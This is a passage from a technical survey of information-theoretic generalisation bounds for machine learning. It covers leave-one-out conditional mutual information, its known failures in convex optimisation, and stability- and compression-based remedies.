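The right-hand side is the leave-one-out KL in the opposite direction. When both distributions are Gaussian with the same covariance, the two directions give the same value.

To get from loo-CMI to the generalisation gap, Rammal and colleagues compare the average loss on the other n − 1 members with the loss on member u. If u is drawn independently of the weights, this difference averages to zero, and its possible values span at most n/(n − 1) for losses between 0 and 1. If u is the member that was really left out, the difference averages to minus the gap. The variational formula from the previous section then gives

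|gap| ≤ (n/(n − 1)) × E[ √(loo-CMI/2) ],

where the expectation is over pools.

A finite measure does not guarantee a useful bound here either. With deterministic training on continuous data, each omission typically gives different weights, so the weights identify U exactly. The loo-CMI is then ln n, and the bound on the gap exceeds 1 for every n. Rammal and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise to the weights or the predictions, as in the smoothing described earlier.

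### Measurements on image classifiers

Their experiments used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on MIT-67 (indoor scenes) and Oxford Pets (cat and dog breeds). They retrained after removing each of ten images in turn, with three random seeds, and added noise of standard deviation 0.1 to the predictions.

| | MIT-67 | Oxford Pets |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0 | 0 |
| Test error | 0.339 | 0.134 |
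| Limit on the gap, from predictions | 0.493 | 0.514 |

Both limits are below 1, which is unusual for networks of this size. They are only estimates, because they rest on ten omitted images per dataset. They also apply to the noisy predictions, and adding more noise lowers the limits but makes the noisy model less accurate.

The paper gives weight-based bounds of 9.65 and 8.51, and rightly calls them vacuous. But these values can't follow from the theorem, because the information is at most ln n, so bounds this large would require more than e^140 training images.

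### Models that fit their data perfectly

The information in a model's losses can be far more useful than the information in its weights. Haghifam, Moran and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Generalization via Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information*, study classifiers that make no training errors. They use a pool of n + 1 examples and leave one out. An observer sees a list with a 1 for each pool member that the model gets wrong and a 0 for each of the others. The only possible 1 is at the left-out member. If it appears, it identifies that member and so reveals ln(n + 1) nats. For an observer who sees the list but not the pool, the information is exactly

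error rate on new data × ln(n + 1).

Knowing the pool can add a little information, because a list of zeros may also be informative. For example, a threshold learner may be certain to make an error when a particular member is missing, so a list of zeros shows that this member is not the missing one. The extra information is at most the entropy of a coin whose probability of heads equals the model's error rate. With 10,000 training examples and an error rate of 1%, the total information is therefore between 0.092 and 0.148 nats.

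This leads to an optimal result for VC classes when some classifier in the class makes no errors. The proof uses an older method, the one-inclusion graph algorithm. Given n labelled inputs and one unlabelled input, it lists every labelling of the n + 1 inputs that the class allows. At most two labellings agree with the known labels. If there is only one, the algorithm uses it to predict the missing label. If there are two, it tosses a coin whose bias depends only on the inputs. With well-chosen biases, the leave-one-out error is at most d/(n + 1).

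The resulting bound on the expected error rate is close to 2d/(n + 1), which is optimal up to a constant factor. With d = 10 and 10,000 examples, it is 0.21%. Steinke and Zakynthinou's bound, which has an extra factor of ln n, gives 2.8%. They had posed removing that factor as an open problem.

But an exact formula isn't necessarily a good explanation. When the information in the losses equals the error rate times a constant, measuring that information is equivalent to measuring the error rate. Haghifam, Moran and colleagues suggest explaining good performance with the loosest quantity that still gives an adequate bound.

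Their result also doesn't apply to the weights. If a gap separates the two classes, a threshold learner can put its cut-off anywhere in the gap and use the extra decimal places to encode its whole training set. The error rate still falls as 1/n, but the cut-off reveals which pool member is missing.

### A use in distillation, and what loo-CMI gives up

Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *In Good GRACEs*, use loo-CMI to motivate a method for choosing teachers in distillation, where a small "student" language model trains on text written by a larger "teacher". The strongest teacher is not always the best one for a given student. The method gives each teacher a score, where lower is better, using only the student's gradients on a small sample of that teacher's text. It splits the sample into parts and measures the gradients in each part, giving more weight to directions that are rare in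 the other parts.

The score is linked to loo-CMI through a bound on how much one noisy gradient step reveals about which prompt was left out. Up to a constant, the bound is the score divided by σ²n², where σ is the noise level and n is the number of prompts. Across 15 teachers and two sets of mathematics problems, the score's rank correlation with student performance reached 86%. Choosing the teacher by this score improved the student's performance by up to 7.4% over using the strongest teacher. Because the bound covers one step and students train for many, these results are better evidence for the score than for the theory behind it.

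Lu, Frey and colleagues (2026), in *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors*, warn that loo-CMI is cheap to compute but can be loose. One of their examples is a learner that outputs the average of n random bits and has squared error as its loss. For fair bits, the true gap is 1/(2n). An observer who knows the pool can subtract the training total from the pool's total and read off the missing bit. The loo-CMI therefore stays close to ln 2 however large n is. With 100 training bits, the limits on the gap are:

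| Information used | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|
| loo-CMI | 0.59 |
| About all coin tosses, with the pool known | 0.23 |
| About one example, with nothing else known | 0.05 |
| True gap | 0.005 |

Lu and colleagues place these measures in one framework, where n training examples come from a pool of n + m. Setting m = 1 gives loo-CMI, and letting m grow without limit recovers bounds that use no pool. Other values of m give new bounds, which were tighter than several earlier bounds in their examples. Lu and colleagues also tighten some bounds by assuming that the observer knows only one pool member.

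### Independent of every example, but far from the true loss

The per-example information I(W; Z_i) gives the best limit in that table, but it limits only the expected gap. Harutyunyan, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2022), in *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds*, construct a learner for which it is zero for every example, although the training loss is usually far from the true loss:

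1. The examples are random strings of bits, long enough that repeats are very unlikely.
2. The learner divides all possible strings into groups of n. The training set forms one group, and the learner forms the others at random.
3. The loss of a string is 0 if its group contains an even number of ones in total, and 1 if the number is odd.

All training examples are in the same group, so the training loss is either 0 or 1. About half of the other groups have an odd total, so the expected loss on fresh data is close to ½. The gap is therefore close to +½ or −½. These values cancel in expectation, as the per-example bound requires, but the expected squared gap is at least 1/16, and close to ¼ for long strings.

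The learner's output is independent of any single example because every string belongs to exactly one group, and nothing distinguishes the group that holds the training set from the others. Someone who knows the other n − 1 examples can find their group and identify its one remaining member. For strings of 100 bits, the unique information is therefore about 69 nats per example, close to the maximum. The exclusive-or example at the start works the same way.

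The pool measures differ in a similar way. An observer who knows only one pair of candidates can't tell which candidate was used, but an observer who knows the whole pool can look for a selection that forms a single group.

Harutyunyan, Ver Steeg and Galstyan also prove that information about pairs of examples is enough to bound the squared gap. The intuition is that squaring an average loss produces products of losses on two examples. The expected squared gap is also known to be at most (I(W; S) + c)/n for some constant c. By the chain of inequalities in the previous section, it is therefore at most the average leave-one-out KL plus c/n. So when the examples are independent, a small leave-one-out KL rules out this kind of hidden overfitting.

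### Convex problems where accurate learners reveal their data

However, a large leave-one-out KL does not imply overfitting. The clearest evidence comes from stochastic convex optimisation, where each example defines a convex loss over a convex set of weights, and the learner tries to minimise the expected loss. Gradient descent is known to work well here. Suppose the set has radius R and no loss changes faster than L per unit of distance. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) quotes a stability result that limits the gap to 8LR/√n after n² steps of size R/(Ln^1.5). No method can guarantee that the expected loss approaches its minimum faster than 1/√n.

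The same paper proves that bounds based on I(W; S), on the pool version and on several variants can't establish this rate. It also shows that the common tactic of adding Gaussian noise to the final weights doesn't solve the problem, even when the analyst can tune the noise to the data distribution.

Yueksel works through a simple case that shows how the information gets in. It uses, up to constants, the squared-distance loss of Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*:

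1. Each example z is a list of d random signs, divided by √d so that its length is 1. Suppose the signs are fair.
2. The loss is ½‖w‖² − ⟨w, z⟩, where ⟨w, z⟩ is the dot product. This is half the squared distance from w to z, minus a constant.
3. The weights that minimise the training loss are the average of the n training examples. Their expected loss is 1/(2n) above the best possible value, and the generalisation gap is 1/n, whatever d is.
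4. An observer computes ⟨w, z⟩ for a candidate z. For a training example, the result is 1/n plus a random part from the other examples. For a fresh example, it is only a random part.
5. The random part has a standard deviation of about 1/√(nd), so a training example stands out by about √(d/n) standard deviations.

With 1,000 examples and 100,000 weights, that is ten standard deviations. An observer who knows the pool can then pick the training example from nearly every pair, so the information is close to its cap of n ln 2. The loss has a range of 2, so Steinke and Zakynthinou's limit on the gap is about 2.4, while the true gap is 0.001.

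The leave-one-out KL does no better. If we add independent Gaussian noise to each weight, the product of the leave-one-out KL and the increase in expected loss is about d/(4n²), or 0.025 here. If the noise raises the loss by 0.0005, the same amount as the error from limited data, the KL is 50 nats. Reducing the KL to 0.005 nats would require enough noise to raise the loss by 5.

The information is still a correct measure of leakage, however. The average reveals which examples were in the training set through tiny effects spread across 100,000 weights. Together, these effects identify an example but barely change its loss.

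This case involves one learner and one data distribution. If the signs are known to be fair, a learner could output zero, which is the best answer and reveals nothing. The general theorems therefore apply to learners that are accurate across a family of distributions, and show that any such learner must reveal a lot under at least one of them.

Livni proves this for I(W; S). Any learner whose expected loss approaches the optimum at the rate 1/√n must reveal at least about d/n^3.5 nats under some distribution, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The resulting bound on the gap grows as √d, although the true gap for this loss never exceeds order 1/√n for any learner. *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for the pool version, which Livni had left open. When there are many more weights than examples, a learner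 that is accurate with high probability and uses as little data as possible must reveal a number of nats proportional to n.

### Replies to the failures

KL divergence depends on how well an observer can distinguish two distributions, regardless of how far apart they are. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues therefore also derive bounds from the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Other approaches keep the information term but change its multiplier or what it measures.

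Wang and Mao (2023), in *Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, blame the range of the loss, which multiplies the information term and doesn't shrink with more data. They replace it with a stability parameter: how much a loss can change when one training example changes. One of their bounds has the form

|gap| ≤ √2 × stability parameter × √information.

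The information here is about which of two models was trained on a given example, when their training sets differ only in that example. It can't exceed ln 2, so the bound shrinks at least as fast as the stability parameter.

For the average of sign lists, changing one example changes any loss by at most 4/n. With 1,000 examples, Wang and Mao's limit is at most 0.0047, far below 2.4. But stability alone limits the gap to 0.004, so the information term adds nothing here. That term may matter more in another of their examples, where the usual stability parameter shrinks slowly or not at all, while their bound stays within a constant factor of the true gap.

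Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, compress the model before measuring its information. They multiply the weights by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, then round those numbers. The bound uses the pool information in the rounded list, plus a term for how much the compression changes the generalisation gap. Projecting to k numbers reduces the separation in the sign example from about √(d/n) to about √(k/n) standard deviations. Rounding is also needed because the exact values of even a few numbers could encode the whole training set. Ten numbers, each rounded to one of 1,000 levels, together hold at most 69 nats, a tenth of the cap for 1,000 pairs.

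With this method, Sefidgaran and colleagues prove limits of order 1/√n for the problems of Livni and of Attias and colleagues. They also prove that every learner has a compressed counterpart with a similar gap that does not memorise its training data, and conclude that good generalisation doesn't require memorisation. This is compatible with the earlier theorems because a small gap does not imply a low loss. For example, a model that ignores its data has no gap, but the theorems of Attias and colleagues concern models whose loss is close to the best possible. Measuring the compressed model's information also does not show how much the original weights reveal about the training data.

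The success with perfect classifiers suggests a different remedy, which is to measure the information in the losses instead of the weights. In October 2026, Yueksel showed that this does not help in the convex problems. The observer in this result sees very little: for each pair of candidates, only the difference between their two losses. The result covers a class of convex losses, including logistic loss with a penalty on large weights, and requires the number of weights to be at least proportional to n. Suppose a learner's expected loss is within ε of the best possible for every distribution in the family, and it uses about as few examples as this accuracy allows. If we add Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ to the loss differences, then under the worst distribution they still reveal information of order

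n/(1 + (τ/ε)²).

Without noise, this is proportional to n. Noise as large as ε only halves the expression.

The loss differences have a typical size of about ε, but their possible range doesn't shrink with n. Bounds that multiply the information by this range therefore can't shrink either, although the true gap is at most of order 1/√n. Multiplying by the typical size instead gives a bound of the right order, averaged over the distributions in the family. But Yueksel points out that the typical size alone gives a bound of the same order, with no information term. Stability has the same effect in the sign example, so in both cases the useful part of the bound is the size of the change in the loss.

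The result also implies that, unless δ is at least of order ε, the differential privacy parameter of an accurate learner of this kind must exceed some positive constant, however much data the learner has.

### Bounds for the optimisers used in practice

The May 2026 survey by Leroux and colleagues covers a more demanding guarantee, a limit on the largest gap among all the weights that training visits. Most of these limits combine a term for the shape of the training path with a term for the information the path carries about the data. Leroux and colleagues judge the second term intractable for the optimisers used in practice.

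The newest work replaces it with an assumption called trajectory stability. If a point is chosen on the training path and J training examples are then changed, the new path must contain a matching point whose loss on any example differs by at most βJ on average, for some constant β. Bounds based on this assumption don't require estimating a divergence between distributions over millions of weights, but applying them to a particular optimiser still requires showing that β is small.
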